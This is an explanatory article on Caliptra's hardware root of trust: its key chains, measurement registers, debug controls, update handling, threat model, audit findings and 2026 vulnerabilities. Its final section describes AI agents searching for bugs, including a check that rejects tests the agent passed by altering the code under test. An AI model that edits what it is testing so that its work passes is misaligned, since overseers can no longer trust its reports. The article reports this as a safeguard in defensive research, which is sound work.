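PCR0 is a measurement register in which the ROM has already combined the hash of Caliptra's FMC, the maker's and owner's key hashes, the firmware's security version number, and settings such as the debug state. The FMC then derives the runtime alias from its own CDI and the measurements of the runtime firmware. Finally, the runtime firmware certifies keys in the DPE, which signs on behalf of the rest of the accelerator.

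| Key | What it depends on | Who signs its certificate | What changes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provisioning CA | Maker A's choice | A's root authority, if A has a separate one | A replaces it |
| IDevID | UDS | Provisioning CA | Nothing in normal use |
| LDevID | IDevID CDI and field entropy | IDevID | Filling a field entropy slot |
| FMC alias | LDevID CDI, FMC, signing keys, version numbers and security settings | LDevID | A new FMC or a change to any of those settings |
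| Runtime alias | FMC alias CDI and runtime firmware | FMC alias | New runtime firmware |
| DPE key | Runtime CDI and measurements of other parts of the chip | Runtime alias | A change to any of those measurements |

Changing any of the chip's own keys also changes the keys in the rows below it. The ROM erases the IDevID and LDevID private keys before it starts the FMC, and the FMC withholds its own private key from the runtime firmware. Malware in the runtime firmware therefore cannot sign a false certificate with any of the keys above it.

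#### The firmware certificates

The FMC alias certificate contains two hashes in a MultiTcbInfo extension. One covers the FMC, and the other covers a group of settings, including the lifecycle and debug states, whether the version counter is off, and the hashes of the maker's and owner's public keys.

The hash of the settings complicates the verifier's work. Two customers who run the same firmware with different owner keys will see different hashes, so A cannot publish one reference value for everyone. Each operator has to calculate the expected hash from its own key and the settings it has approved.

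The *owner-key hash* is a SHA-384 hash of a list of the owner's public keys. Caliptra reads these keys from the firmware image at a cold reset. If the fuses are blank and someone loads A's firmware with a different owner's signature, both the settings hash and the FMC alias key change, so a verifier that expects the operator's key will detect the change.

The firmware image also sets the validity dates for both alias certificates. The maker and the owner can each put a start date and an end date in the part of the image they sign, and the owner's dates take precedence. An operator could use this to make the certificates for a firmware release expire after, say, six months, without waiting for A to withdraw the release.

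The runtime alias certificate is simpler. It lists the hash of the runtime firmware and its security version number.

### Two chains for one chip

A sufficiently large quantum computer could work out an ECDSA private key from the public key, which appears in every ECDSA certificate. This is a particular concern for an IDevID, which has to last as long as the accelerator. Slides from CHIPS Alliance (2025) therefore list "Quantum Resilient DICE" among the version 2.0 features.

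The ROM derives two key pairs from each CDI, from the IDevID down to the FMC alias. One is for ECDSA on the P-384 curve, and the other is for ML-DSA-87, the parameter set for the US government's highest security category. The main specification describes each certificate as having both signatures, but the ROM specification shows separate certificates for the two schemes. Each IDevID key signs the certificate for the LDevID key of the same scheme, which creates two parallel chains that start from the same UDS.

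ML-DSA public keys are 2,592 bytes and signatures are 4,627 bytes, compared with 96 bytes each for ECDSA. To save room, the key vault stores a 32-byte seed for each ML-DSA key pair, and Caliptra regenerates the private key from the seed when signing.

Older checking software can keep using the ECDSA chain. But an operator that accepts either chain gets no protection against quantum computers, because a forger would present only the ECDSA one. For that protection, the operator has to require the ML-DSA chain, and A's certificate authorities have to sign their part of it with a quantum-resistant scheme too. Accelerators with Caliptra 1.x do not have an ML-DSA identity, and no firmware update can add one to their ROM.

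The certificate tables in the 2.1 specification have not caught up. They still list only ECDSA, with subject names such as "Caliptra 1.0 IDevID".

### What happens in debug mode

Caliptra uses its real secrets only when debugging is locked. The accelerator supplies a three-bit code. The first bit gives the debug state, and the other two give the chip's lifecycle stage.

| Code | Debugging | Stage of life | Secrets in use |
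|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | Open | Unprovisioned | Debug values, because the fuses have no real secrets yet |
| 101 | Locked | Manufacturing | The chip's real secrets |
| 111 | Locked | Production | The chip's real secrets |
| 011 | Open | Production | A well-known debug UDS and a debug obfuscation key |

If an engineer unlocks a production chip for debugging, Caliptra clears its secrets before the JTAG port opens, and it switches to the debug UDS. The resulting keys do not match the IDevID certificate, and the FMC alias certificate has its debug flag set. The real identity returns only after someone locks debugging and performs a cold reset.

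The specification contradicts itself about the unused codes. Its definitions class all undefined states as insecure, which would require Caliptra to clear its secrets, but a note under the table treats the unused codes as secure. A maker whose wiring could produce any of these codes would need to check how the hardware handles them.

In subsystem mode, the ROM also decides who may open a production chip for debugging:

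1. An engineer asks for one of up to eight levels of access.
2. The ROM replies with the chip's identifier and a 48-byte random number.
3. The engineer returns both values with an ECDSA signature and an ML-DSA signature.
4. The ROM checks that the public keys match a hash stored for that level, then checks the signatures.

A signed permission works on only one chip and for only one attempt. In the manufacturing state, the ROM instead requires a 256-bit password and compares the password's hash with a value in the fuses.

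Protecting the secrets still depends on the code that the accelerator supplies. CHIPS Alliance requires Caliptra to enter an insecure state whenever the larger chip enters a debug state, and the maker has to build the circuit that ensures this. If B built that circuit incorrectly, someone could read customers' data from B's accelerator through a debug port while Caliptra certified that debugging was locked.

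#### Retiring a chip

Fuses only change from 0 to 1, so a chip can destroy a secret by setting all its bits to 1. Makers that want FIPS 140-3 certification have to provide a function that does this to the UDS seed and the field entropy. According to the ROM specification, however, Caliptra 2.0 in subsystem mode cannot erase them completely. An operator scrapping an accelerator that uses this mode should also remove its LDevID from the register, in case someone recovers what is left of the secrets.

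### When a key leaks

If someone steals an accelerator's UDS, the accelerator cannot get a new IDevID, because the seed is in one-time fuses and every IDevID key comes from it. The 2.0 specification from CHIPS Alliance presents renewable identities as a benefit of DICE and says that a new owner need not trust an irrevocable hardware certificate. This applies to the alias keys, which change with the firmware, and to the LDevID as long as a slot is free, but not to the IDevID. CHIPS Alliance accepts this limit and aims for owners to depend on the IDevID as little as possible.

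If the operator programmed field entropy and the thief does not have it, the recorded LDevID is still safe. If the thief also has the field entropy, the operator needs to make verifiers stop accepting the LDevID certificate. There is no standard way to do this, because the accelerator itself issued the certificate and Caliptra has no general revocation service for such certificates.

CHIPS Alliance suggests that the operator keep an *allowlist* of LDevID certificates. The operator can then delete the stolen identity from the list without asking A. But a cloud customer who runs their own verifier would keep accepting the accelerator unless they also had the current list.

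The operator can also set up its own certificate authority, an *owner CA*, to sign the accelerator's IDevID, LDevID or FMC alias public key. Customers would then trust the operator's root certificate, and the operator could publish revocations in the usual way. This takes more work, because Caliptra does not produce signing requests for the LDevID or the FMC alias, and the specification does not cover how to set up an owner CA. Customers would also have to reject the chain that leads to A, or the thief could keep using it.

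The remaining option is to revoke a certificate higher in the chain. If A revokes the IDevID certificate, verifiers that check with A will permanently reject this accelerator, even if the operator could have given it a new LDevID. Revoking the provisioning CA's certificate would invalidate the identity of every chip whose certificate it had signed. That might be justified if someone had stolen the CA's key, but hardly for the loss of one accelerator's UDS.

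## How does Caliptra report updates and vouch for other components?

Caliptra keeps one record of the firmware that is running now and another of all firmware that has run since the last cold reset. A verifier can use the second record to find out whether a flawed version ran before the current one. Caliptra also stores measurements of other parts of the chip and signs reports about them, although it often has to accept those measurements without verifying them.

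### Updates without a restart

An accelerator in a cloud data centre may run for months without a restart, and its operator will not want to stop it for every security fix. Caliptra can therefore replace its own runtime firmware while the rest of the chip keeps working, which CHIPS Alliance calls a *hitless update*. *Caliptra Runtime Firmware v2.0.1* and the matching ROM specification describe the update process as follows.

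1. Another part of the accelerator puts the new firmware in Caliptra's mailbox.
2. Caliptra's runtime firmware locks the mailbox and resets Caliptra's processor but nothing else.
3. The ROM checks the new firmware's signatures, hashes and security version number (SVN), as it does after a cold reset.
4. The FMC measures the new runtime firmware, gives it a new alias key and certificate, and starts it.

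If the check in step 3 fails, Caliptra restarts the firmware it already had and reports an error.

A hitless update cannot change the FMC. A new FMC would need a new certificate signed with the LDevID private key, which the ROM erased during startup. CHIPS Alliance decided that keeping the key available would be a security weakness, so a fix to the FMC must wait for a cold reset. The ROM also rejects a hitless update if the owner's keys or the choice of the maker's signing keys has changed since the last cold reset. The operator must separately save the new firmware to permanent storage, or the accelerator will revert to the old version the next time it loses power.

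In subsystem mode, the chip's other firmware can change without a restart too. Caliptra checks each new image against the signed manifest while the old one is still running. To update the MCU, Caliptra clears the MCU's go bit, and the hardware waits for the MCU to reach a safe stopping point before resetting it. Caliptra then copies in the new firmware and sets the go bit again. The MCU is unavailable after the reset, so the chipmaker has to make the rest of the accelerator hold its requests until the MCU is running again. The aim is for the update to finish before any customer's work times out.

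### Current and cumulative measurements

Suppose two accelerators started with version A of Caliptra's firmware and now run version C, but only the first ran version B in between. If each accelerator recorded only its starting and current versions, their records would be identical. An operator who later learned of a serious flaw in version B could not tell which accelerator had run it.

Caliptra solves this with its PCRs, the measurement registers. Firmware cannot write a value of its choice into a PCR. It can only *extend* the register, which combines the old value with a new measurement:

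new value = H(old value || measurement)

A *current* register returns to zero at each update before Caliptra extends it, so it reflects only the latest firmware. A *cumulative* register returns to zero only at a cold reset, so its value depends on every measurement since then and on their order.

| Register | Type | What it covers | Who extends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCR0 | Current | FMC, signing keys and security settings | ROM |
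| PCR1 | Cumulative | The same items since the last cold reset | ROM |
| PCR2 | Current | Runtime firmware and its manifest | FMC |
| PCR3 | Cumulative | The same items since the last cold reset | FMC |
| PCR4 to PCR30 | Depends on use | Measurements from other components | Runtime firmware, on request |
| PCR31 | Cumulative | Measurements that other components have stashed | ROM and runtime firmware |

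The insecure toy function from the second section shows the effect. It sets a register's next value to (old² + measurement) mod 101. In this example, versions A, B and C have measurements of 12, 30 and 45.

| | First accelerator | Second accelerator |
|---|---|---|
| Versions run | A, B, C | A, C |
| Current register | 45 | 45 |
| Cumulative register after A | 12 | 12 |
| Cumulative register after B | 73 | (did not run) |
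| Cumulative register after C | 21 | 88 |

The current registers match, but the cumulative ones differ. The verifier can't interpret a cumulative value such as 21 by itself, so it also needs an ordered log of the measurements. It repeats the calculation from the log and compares the result with the register. The log can be kept in unprotected storage because removing, adding or reordering an entry changes the result.

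CHIPS Alliance warns that Caliptra's internal log does not survive an update, so the accelerator's software should copy it before each update. Without a copy, the verifier still has the register but no log to check against it. If the maker has published only a few versions, the verifier could try the possible sequences until one matches the register.

### Has this chip run version B?

CHIPS Alliance works through a case in which versions A and C are presumed good and version B is known to be bad. The operator wants to confirm that an accelerator has not run B since its last cold reset. Its verifier sends a nonce and receives six pieces of evidence:

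1. Certificates that lead from a trusted authority to the chip's LDevID.
2. The FMC alias certificate, signed with the LDevID key, which contains the FMC's measurement.
3. The runtime alias certificate, signed with the FMC alias key, which contains the measurement of the runtime firmware now running.
4. A *leaf certificate*, the last in the chain, signed with the runtime alias key. It contains the value of PCR3 and the measurements of other components.
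5. The log of what went into PCR3.
6. The nonce, signed with the private key that belongs to the leaf certificate.

The verifier must check these items in order. The first two establish that the chip is genuine and its FMC is good, and a good FMC will have measured the runtime firmware correctly. The third identifies the running version. If it is version B, the verifier stops, because B could have put a false PCR3 value in the leaf certificate.

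If version A or C is running, the verifier can accept the PCR3 value. It recalculates that value from the log and looks for version B in it. Finally, it checks the signature over the nonce. Caliptra uses a leaf key only while the measurements in the key's certificate match the current state, so a valid signature also shows that those measurements are current.

Version B cannot hide that it ran, because the FMC recorded B's measurement in PCR3 before starting it and B cannot clear that register. Even if B could extend PCR3 again, it would need an input that returned the register to its earlier value. Such an input is easy to find for the toy function, where extending 73 with 36 gives 12, as though B had never run, but nobody knows how to find one for SHA-384.

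B also cannot tamper with its successor, version C. The ROM checks C before C runs, and the FMC gives C an alias key that B never had. C inherits some data that B left in memory, but this data contains only measurements, not secrets or executable code, and C treats it as potentially malicious.

However, B could have altered those inherited measurements, which describe the accelerator's other components. Version C checks that the stored records have the right structure and that the entry for Caliptra's own history matches the hardware register. If either check fails, C turns off attestation until the next cold reset. But if B changed only the hash of, for example, the memory controller's firmware, both checks would still pass.

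If the log contains version B, the operator should distrust the other components' measurements and perform a cold reset. The operator should save the evidence first, because the reset also clears PCR3. An accelerator that has lost power since running B has no record of it.

#### A signed copy of the registers

The verifier can also ask for a *PCR quote*, in which Caliptra signs the values of all 32 PCRs together with the nonce. It signs with the FMC alias key, and the hardware prevents the firmware from choosing the key or changing the values. A quote should therefore give the true value of PCR3 even if version B is running.

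PCR quotes have another advantage for an operator worried about quantum computers, because they are available with either ECDSA or post-quantum ML-DSA signatures. In version 2.0.1 of the runtime firmware, leaf keys use only ECDSA, even though the certificates above them are available with ML-DSA.

### Counting resets

Other components of the accelerator can also be updated, and they can be partially reset. When a component reloads the same firmware after a partial reset, its cumulative measurement changes. The verifier may have a log of updates but not of resets, in which case it cannot recompute the measurement from the log alone.

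CHIPS Alliance solves this with a *reboot counter* for each component. In its example, the letters stand for versions of one component's firmware.

| Event | Counter | Log entry |
|---|---|---|
| Cold boot with firmware A | 0 | (0, A) |
| Partial reset | 1 | None |
| Update to firmware B | 2 | (2, B) |
| Two partial resets | 4 | None |

The verifier receives the two log entries and the final counter value of 4. Firmware A was in place at counts 0 and 1, and firmware B at counts 2, 3 and 4. The verifier therefore extends a register with A, A, B, B, B and compares the result with the cumulative measurement from Caliptra.

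If an attacker deleted the entry for firmware B, the verifier would calculate A, A, A, A, A and get a different result. A false counter would also change the result. For example, a value of 5 would add another B. This check matters because the signature does not cover the counters that Caliptra returns with a PCR quote.

Caliptra increases the counter and extends the measurement only when something on the chip notifies it of a change. If a component reloads its firmware without notifying Caliptra, neither value changes.

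### How DPE covers the rest of the chip

Caliptra occupies a tiny part of an accelerator that may contain many processors, each with its own firmware. It reports on them through its DPE, the interface that uses DICE keys on other components' behalf.

DPE is a Trusted Computing Group standard that other designs use too. According to Trusted Firmware-A, an open-source firmware project for Arm processors, a security block called RSE uses a DPE to store boot measurements and present them as a certificate chain. The Trusted Computing Group's *DICE Protection Environment Command Response Buffer* defines a hardware interface that a component can use to send commands to a DPE.

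Trusted Firmware-M's *DICE Protection Environment* (DPE) documents a separate implementation for smaller Arm processors. It explains that each component using a DPE refers to its records, called a *context*, through a handle that reveals nothing about the contents.

Suppose an accelerator's security processor is about to start the memory controller's firmware. With Caliptra's DPE, the process would be as follows.

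1. The security processor hashes the firmware and sends the hash to Caliptra with a command called *DeriveContext*.
2. Caliptra adds a record to a tree of measurements. The record contains the component's current and cumulative measurements, a label for the type of component and the identity of the sender.
3. The security processor repeats this for each further piece of firmware before starting it.
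4. When it needs a certificate, it sends *CertifyKey*. Caliptra collects the measurements from the latest record back to the root of the tree, derives a key pair from them and signs a leaf certificate that lists them.
5. When it needs a signature, it sends *Sign*. Caliptra derives the same key pair again, signs the message and erases the private key.

CHIPS Alliance specifies the derivation in steps 4 and 5:

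DPE CDI = KDF(Runtime CDI, label, measurements)

Leaf key pair = KeyGen(DPE CDI)

The caller chooses the label, so it can obtain separate keys for separate purposes. PCR3 is also an input, so a change to the memory controller's firmware or to Caliptra's own produces a new leaf key that the old certificate no longer matches. The certificate reports each component's current measurement as a firmware hash and its cumulative measurement in the *IntegrityRegisters* field. The Trusted Computing Group's draft of version 1.3 also includes this field.

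#### Signing for an SPDM responder

The responder, the part of the accelerator that answers SPDM requests, is usually outside Caliptra. In passive mode it might be software on one of the accelerator's own processors, and in subsystem mode it is the MCU. When the operator's nonce arrives in an SPDM challenge, the responder prepares the reply, has Caliptra sign it, and returns the signature and the certificate chain.

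The verifier communicates only with the responder, but the signature depends on Caliptra's identity and the measurements in the tree. The responder can be large and complicated without holding the private key. A component can use the same service to prove its identity to a separate TPM on the circuit board.

#### Why a small block is enough

Caliptra does not need to store or run the accelerator's firmware to report on it. It uses a SHA-384 hash, which takes up 48 bytes regardless of the firmware's size. Each record in Caliptra's tree contains two hashes and two four-byte labels, for a total of 104 bytes. The DPE supports 32 contexts, so their measurement data fits in 3,328 bytes.

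The number of contexts limits how much detail a report can contain. By default, 16 contexts belong to one privileged component and 16 to everything else, which prevents a faulty component from using up all the space. Caliptra needs two of the privileged contexts, and measurements stashed before its firmware started can occupy eight more, which may leave only six. The privileged component can change the division between the two groups. A maker could also combine several hashes into one measurement, but this would make it harder for the verifier to identify which piece of firmware had changed.

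### When the measuring component is wrong

Caliptra's signature shows that it received a measurement. In passive mode, it does not show that the measurement is true.

The earlier warning about false hashes therefore applies to DPE too. If the security processor submits the approved hash for the memory controller's firmware but starts different code, Caliptra derives the usual leaf key and the verifier approves the accelerator.

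The chain of measurements offers some protection. If an earlier stage measured the security processor's firmware correctly and that firmware is on a list of bad versions, the verifier will reject the accelerator. But if the attacker took over an approved version while it was running, every later measurement from that processor is unreliable, and the verifier cannot detect this from the report.

From version 1.2, Caliptra can also compare measurements with a signed manifest, which holds up to 127 hashes. The owner must sign this manifest, but the maker may waive its own signature. Caliptra approves or rejects each hash that a component submits. This check can detect the wrong firmware before it starts, but only if the component submits the firmware's true hash. CHIPS Alliance acknowledges that Caliptra 1.x cannot enforce the result, so the surrounding chip determines whether to request approval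 and whether to act on a rejection.

Subsystem mode, in which Caliptra calculates most of the hashes itself, is much less exposed to this problem. Both modes produce similar leaf certificates, so an operator comparing two makers' accelerators should also ask which component calculated each hash.

### Refusing old firmware

Caliptra refuses firmware whose SVN is lower than a counter in the fuses. The SVN is separate from the ordinary version number, and a maker raises it only when older firmware has become unsafe.

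Suppose releases 5.0 and 5.1 have SVN 3, and release 5.2, which fixes a serious flaw, has SVN 4. While the fuse counter is at 3, the accelerator accepts all three releases. An operator who finds that 5.1 causes crashes can go back to 5.0. CHIPS Alliance calls this ability to roll back critical for the largest cloud companies. Once somebody raises the counter to 4, Caliptra permanently refuses 5.0 and 5.1.

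Installing release 5.2 therefore doesn't complete the fix, because an attacker who can replace the stored firmware can bring back the flawed release until the operator raises the fuse counter. Raising the counter immediately is risky, because the operator would have no earlier release to fall back on if 5.2 turned out to be faulty. The FMC alias certificate lists both the firmware's SVN and the fuse counter, so a verifier can find accelerators that have the fix but would still accept the old firmware.

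The fuses limit how often this can happen. Each counter must support values up to at least 64, and CHIPS Alliance expects makers to raise them sparingly. Version 2.1 adds a separate counter for the manifest of other components' firmware, so a maker can revoke an old manifest without raising the SVN of Caliptra's own firmware.

### A key that survives updates

An update changes the firmware's DICE secrets, so the new firmware normally cannot read data that the old firmware encrypted. A key that never changed would avoid this problem, but it would also let flawed old firmware read data written by its replacement.

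Caliptra's compromise is a *key ladder*, a series of keys with one for each SVN. Firmware can calculate the keys for its own SVN and all lower ones, but not for higher ones. CHIPS Alliance builds the ladder from the top down. If the maximum SVN were 10, the keys would be:

*K*₁₀ = KDF(LDevID CDI, "si_init", lifecycle and debug states)

*K*₉ = KDF(*K*₁₀, "si_extend")

*K*₈ = KDF(*K*₉, "si_extend")

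and so on down to *K*₀. The ROM starts with *K*₁₀ and applies the one-way step as many times as the firmware's SVN falls short of 10.

| Firmware's SVN | One-way steps | Key it receives | Other keys it can calculate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | *K*₃ | *K*₂ to *K*₀ |
| 4 | 6 | *K*₄ | *K*₃ to *K*₀ |
| 10 | 0 | *K*₁₀ | *K*₉ to *K*₀ |

Firmware with SVN 4 receives a key that has been through six steps. It can apply the seventh itself to obtain *K*₃, read the old data and encrypt it again with *K*₄. Firmware with SVN 3 would have to reverse a step to obtain *K*₄, which nobody knows how to do. (Each step works like a hash, but Caliptra uses a key derivation function to comply with the US government's cryptographic rules.)

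The ladder protects new data even if nobody has raised the fuse counter. An attacker may start the old release, but that release will not receive *K*₄, and changing its SVN would invalidate the maker's signature. The ladder cannot protect data that is still encrypted with *K*₃, so the new firmware has to re-encrypt anything that should stay secret.

The ladder's inputs do not include a firmware hash, so an update with the same SVN leaves the key unchanged. If a bug has leaked *K*₃, the maker must raise the SVN to get a key that the attacker cannot calculate. The keys also change if the owner programs new field entropy or the chip enters debug mode.

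Hitless updates need an extra rule because flawed firmware may have run since the last cold reset. The ROM therefore tracks the lowest SVN loaded since that reset and keeps the ladder at that level. If an accelerator starts with SVN 3 and updates to SVN 4 without restarting, it keeps *K*₃. If it starts with SVN 4 and then loads SVN 3, the ROM replaces *K*₄ with *K*₃ before the older firmware starts. Returning to SVN 4 does not restore *K*₄ without a cold reset, because the ROM no longer has the secret at the top of the ladder.

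### Sealed secrets and power cycles

A server may also have secrets, such as the key to an encrypted disk, that it should recover only if the accelerator is in an approved state. Storing a secret under such a condition is called *sealing*. Caliptra does not seal secrets itself, but a TPM can seal a secret and release it only to a host that can use a particular DPE leaf key.

Leaf keys depend on a component's history, which can cause a problem after a restart. In an example from CHIPS Alliance, a processor starts with microcode A, then updates to B and then C without restarting, giving it the history A, B, C. The operator has saved C to permanent storage, so after the next power cycle the history is just C. The processor is running the same microcode as before, but its leaf key is different and the TPM will not release the secret.

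The DPE can prevent this with a *simulation context*, which calculates what a leaf key would be for a history that has not happened yet:

1. Before the power cycle, the chip asks the DPE for the leaf public key that would follow from a history of C alone.
2. The host, which can still open the secret, seals it again under a condition that the predicted key will satisfy.
3. After the power cycle, Caliptra derives the predicted key and the TPM releases the secret.

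An unexpected power cut after an update would leave no time for the first two steps. The operator should therefore reseal secrets soon after each update and keep a recovery copy elsewhere.

Simulation also cannot predict keys for a different version of Caliptra's own firmware, because every leaf key depends on the runtime CDI and one version cannot access another's CDI. If new Caliptra firmware is in permanent storage but not yet running, the operator must install it as a hitless update before running the simulation.

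Even then, the predicted leaf key may be wrong if the SVN has changed. The FMC alias key depends on the fuse counter and on the SVN of the firmware that Caliptra loaded at the last cold reset, and a hitless update does not change it. If the new firmware has a higher SVN, or somebody has raised the fuse counter, the next cold reset should change the FMC alias key and all the keys below it, including the leaf key. CHIPS Alliance does not address this case in its discussion of sealing, so an operator should test it before relying on simulation for a security update.

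## How well does Caliptra withstand attack?

Reviewers keep finding security flaws in Caliptra's ROM and firmware. The project has corrected the flaws it has published, but manufacturers cannot update the ROM in chips they have already built. How well an accelerator resists an attacker with physical access depends mostly on the chipmaker, and reviewers cannot determine that from the shared code.

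### The threat model

CHIPS Alliance sorts attackers by their tools, access and skill. A remote attacker can only send commands, data and software. A physical attacker can also reach the chip's pins and measure the heat, sound and radiation it gives off. "Proficient" attackers know how to disturb a running chip or infer secrets from its power use, and "experts" can also open the package and probe the circuits inside.

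| What needs protection | Threat | Attacker's skill | Listed defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| UDS seed and field entropy in the fuses | Invasive analysis of the fuses | Expert | Shielded fuses |
| UDS, CDIs and private keys | Software that reads them, or side channels | Proficient | Key vault and side-channel protections |
| Keys that authenticate firmware | Glitching | Proficient | Repeated decisions, error checks and sensors |
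| ROM code as it runs | Glitching | Proficient | Repeated decisions and sensors |
| Debug and test features | Using them to extract secrets or redirect startup | Proficient | Debug controls in Caliptra and the larger chip |

Physical attacks are in scope as long as the package stays closed. These include radiation from radio to ultraviolet, changes to a pin's voltage, and liquid nitrogen poured over the package. CHIPS Alliance strongly recommends countermeasures against fault injection and power analysis but does not require them.

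The specification's scope rules exclude attackers who open the package, but its table of assets lists invasive fuse analysis among the threats to the UDS seed. CHIPS Alliance probably expects such attacks but cannot stop them in its own design, because the chipmaker supplies the fuses. If A uses unshielded fuses, a well-equipped laboratory may be able to read the seed from one of A's accelerators. The laboratory would still need the obfuscation key, which may be the same in every chip of that model.

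### Glitches, side channels and time

An attacker can glitch a chip by changing its supply voltage or clock, or by using an electromagnetic pulse or a flash of light. If the fault affects the instruction that rejects a bad signature, the chip may start firmware it should have refused.

A *side channel* is an unintended source of information about a calculation, such as the time it takes or the power it uses. One measurement is usually too noisy to reveal a key, but an attacker who can make the chip use the same key thousands of times can combine the measurements.

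Both kinds of attack are more likely to succeed the longer the attacker keeps trying. Kisliakov, Puncer Kugler and colleagues explained in *Caliptra Security Assessment* (2023) that software defences against glitching only lower the success rate, and that a physical attacker often has the device for long enough to keep trying. If one attempt in 100,000 succeeds and a machine makes five attempts a second, the attacker needs about five and a half hours on average. A defence that makes success a hundred times rarer raises this to 23 days. Somebody would probably notice an accelerator missing from a data centre for that long, but it could easily spend 23 days in a warehouse.

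A supply-chain attacker may also need to succeed only once, because they can copy the UDS and return the accelerator to its box. The operator then relies on field entropy and careful onboarding for protection.

Kisliakov and colleagues consider hardware defences the most effective. These include fast sensors that detect abnormal voltage or current, and circuits that detect signals arriving at the wrong time. Caliptra leaves such sensors to the chipmaker.

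### The 2023 audit

Microsoft hired NCC Group, the security company where Kisliakov and colleagues work, to examine Caliptra before its first full release. The *Public Report* (2023) gives the version as 0.9. Two consultants spent 30 person-days reviewing the ROM, the FMC and the runtime firmware. The hardware code was out of scope, but they consulted it where necessary and briefly checked the circuits for elliptic-curve signatures.

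A security review of Caliptra produced 26 findings, of which two were high risk, five medium, six low and 13 informational. One of the high-risk flaws could have defeated secure boot. Caliptra shared a hashing circuit with the rest of the chip but did not fully lock it, so malicious code elsewhere on the chip could make Caliptra verify a clean firmware image but load a malicious one.

The other high-risk flaw was in the DPE. Adding a component to one branch of the measurement tree could change the key for another branch. The chip might then return a certificate for one key and sign the verifier's challenge with a different one.

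The audit also examined *control-flow integrity*, Caliptra's main software defence against glitching. The code reads a counter before it calls an important function, the function adds one to the counter, and the code then checks for that increase. If a glitch has skipped the function, the check fails and Caliptra stops. Random delays make it harder to time the glitch.

This defence covered only ROM functions that a developer had marked. It did not protect reads from fuses or registers, where a glitch might change a setting such as the debug state. Kisliakov and colleagues compared adding such protections throughout a large program to playing whack-a-mole.

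The consultants were more positive about the choice of Rust, a programming language that prevents many memory errors. They found only one memory-corruption bug, and its impact was low. But the firmware contained hundreds of blocks marked "unsafe", where Rust relaxes some of its checks, and the consultants did not have time to review them all.

The project made its fixes before NCC Group published the report in October 2023. The summary lists all findings as fixed, but the detailed table marks one informational finding as "Risk Accepted".

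### Five advisories in 2026

A *CVE* is an entry in a public catalogue of security flaws. CHIPS Alliance says the Caliptra project can issue its own CVE numbers, which makes it easier for chipmakers to coordinate their responses. In the summer of 2026, the project published five advisories about its ROM and firmware. They matter most for subsystem mode, in which Caliptra is supposed to control what the rest of the chip runs.

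The most severe flaw scores 7.2 out of 10. Caliptra's runtime firmware checked a function's result incorrectly, so an attacker could bypass its verification of new MCU firmware during a hitless update. Lutra Security's *MCU Firmware Update Authentication Bypass on Caliptra Core* (2026) credits a team at Nvidia with the discovery. Versions 2.0.2 and 2.1.1 of the runtime firmware fix the flaw, and manufacturers can send them to chips already in use.

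A flaw in the ROM is harder to deal with. According to NIST's *CVE-2026-11835 Detail* (2026), ROM versions 2.1.0 and 2.1.1 did not check that new Caliptra firmware was in the memory area reserved for it. An attacker could direct Caliptra to a different area and change the firmware after Caliptra verified it but before Caliptra loaded it. Attestation would still report the hash of the original, approved image.

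This is another gap between checking and use, like the one in Hristozov and colleagues' attack, but here the attacker does not need to keep an old key. The operator's verifier would receive a valid certificate chain, approved measurements and a fresh signature.

The project rated the flaw medium severity (5.6). To exploit it, an attacker must already control the MCU's firmware and be able to write to unprotected memory that Caliptra can read. The flaw in MCU updates might give an attacker that control on a chip that still has the older runtime firmware. Lutra Security's *Caliptra Update-Reset Secure-Boot Bypass via Attacker-Chosen AXI Staging Address (TOCTOU)* (2026) lists ROM 2.1.2 as unaffected, but only new chips can have that ROM.

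Another advisory, OSV's *CVE-2026-11836*, concerns signed debug permissions, each of which should work on only one chip. Affected versions accept a permission issued for a different chip if both chips trust the same debug keys, though a random challenge still prevents anyone from reusing an old permission. The flaw is in several 2.0 and 2.1 versions of both the ROM and the firmware, but its practical impact is small because the people who can sign these permissions already have authority to unlock every chip that trusts their keys.

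The remaining two vulnerabilities are in the runtime firmware. OSV's *CVE-2026-7328* describes commands that accepted memory addresses without checking them, so a local attacker could stop Caliptra from working. Any further damage depends on how the maker has connected Caliptra to the rest of the chip. OSV's *CVE-2026-6458* concerns Caliptra's encryption service, which adds a tag to encrypted data so that the recipient can detect changes. In some cases the tag did not cover the first part of the data, so someone could alter that part without being detected.

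### Searching for bugs with AI agents

*MJOLNIR*, a November 2026 study by MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues, provides much of the evidence about Caliptra's remaining bugs. The system it describes, also called MJOLNIR, uses AI agents (language models that can use tools such as code search) to look for security bugs in roots of trust. A general-purpose bug finder may lack information about which parts of a chip Caliptra should distrust, and it may mistake a deliberate second check for redundant code. MacDonald and colleagues therefore gave every agent that judged code a threat model for the project, at most 90 lines long.

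1. One agent reads the project's documents and code, and summarises its trust boundaries and intentional defences.
2. Other agents examine the source files one by one and report possible bugs.
3. Another agent merges duplicate reports.
4. A sceptical reviewer rejects reports that the code and the threat model do not support.
5. For each remaining report, an agent tries to write a test that triggers the bug in the project's own test system.
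6. The reviewer examines the result. An automatic check refuses to count a test as proof if the agent changed the code it was supposed to test.

The team tried this on six targets in three open-source projects: Caliptra; OpenTitan, a security chip used in Chromebooks; and OpenPRoT, firmware for chips that check a server's other components.

| Target | Confirmed findings |
|---|---|
| Caliptra runtime firmware (nine runs) | 37 |
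| Caliptra MCU ROM and communication protocols | 9 |
| Caliptra DPE | 0 |
| OpenTitan boot firmware | 3 |
| OpenTitan hardware code | 5 |
| OpenPRoT services | 10 |
| Total | 64 |

The maintainers confirmed all 64 as previously unknown and relevant to security. On Caliptra's runtime firmware, MJOLNIR's *precision*, the share of judged reports that were real bugs, ranged from 83.3% to 100% depending on the model. Gemini 3.8 Flash had 24 correct reports out of 24, Claude Sonnet 5.5 had three out of three, and Gemini 4 Argon had ten out of a sample of 12. Simpler agents using Gemini 3.8 Flash had a precision of 66.7% to 78.6%.

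#### What counts as a bug

MacDonald and colleagues count a bug if an attacker's input can violate one of the project's security objectives, or if the code lacks a defence that the threat model requires. They don't require a demonstrated attack on deployed hardware. For example, a missing defence against glitching counts even though an attacker would also need physical access and a successful glitch to exploit it.

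The reviewers often disagreed about how to apply this definition. On the 56 reports that more than one Caliptra maintainer judged, pairs of reviewers agreed only 51% of the time, which was no better than chance by the study's measure. One reviewer rejected 32 of the 56 and another rejected 15, largely because the first gave more weight to whether an attacker could exploit the bug by itself. The study team settled the 26 disputes and counted 20 of those reports as real. Six of the 24 Gemini 3.8 Flash reports counted as correct depended on these decisions.

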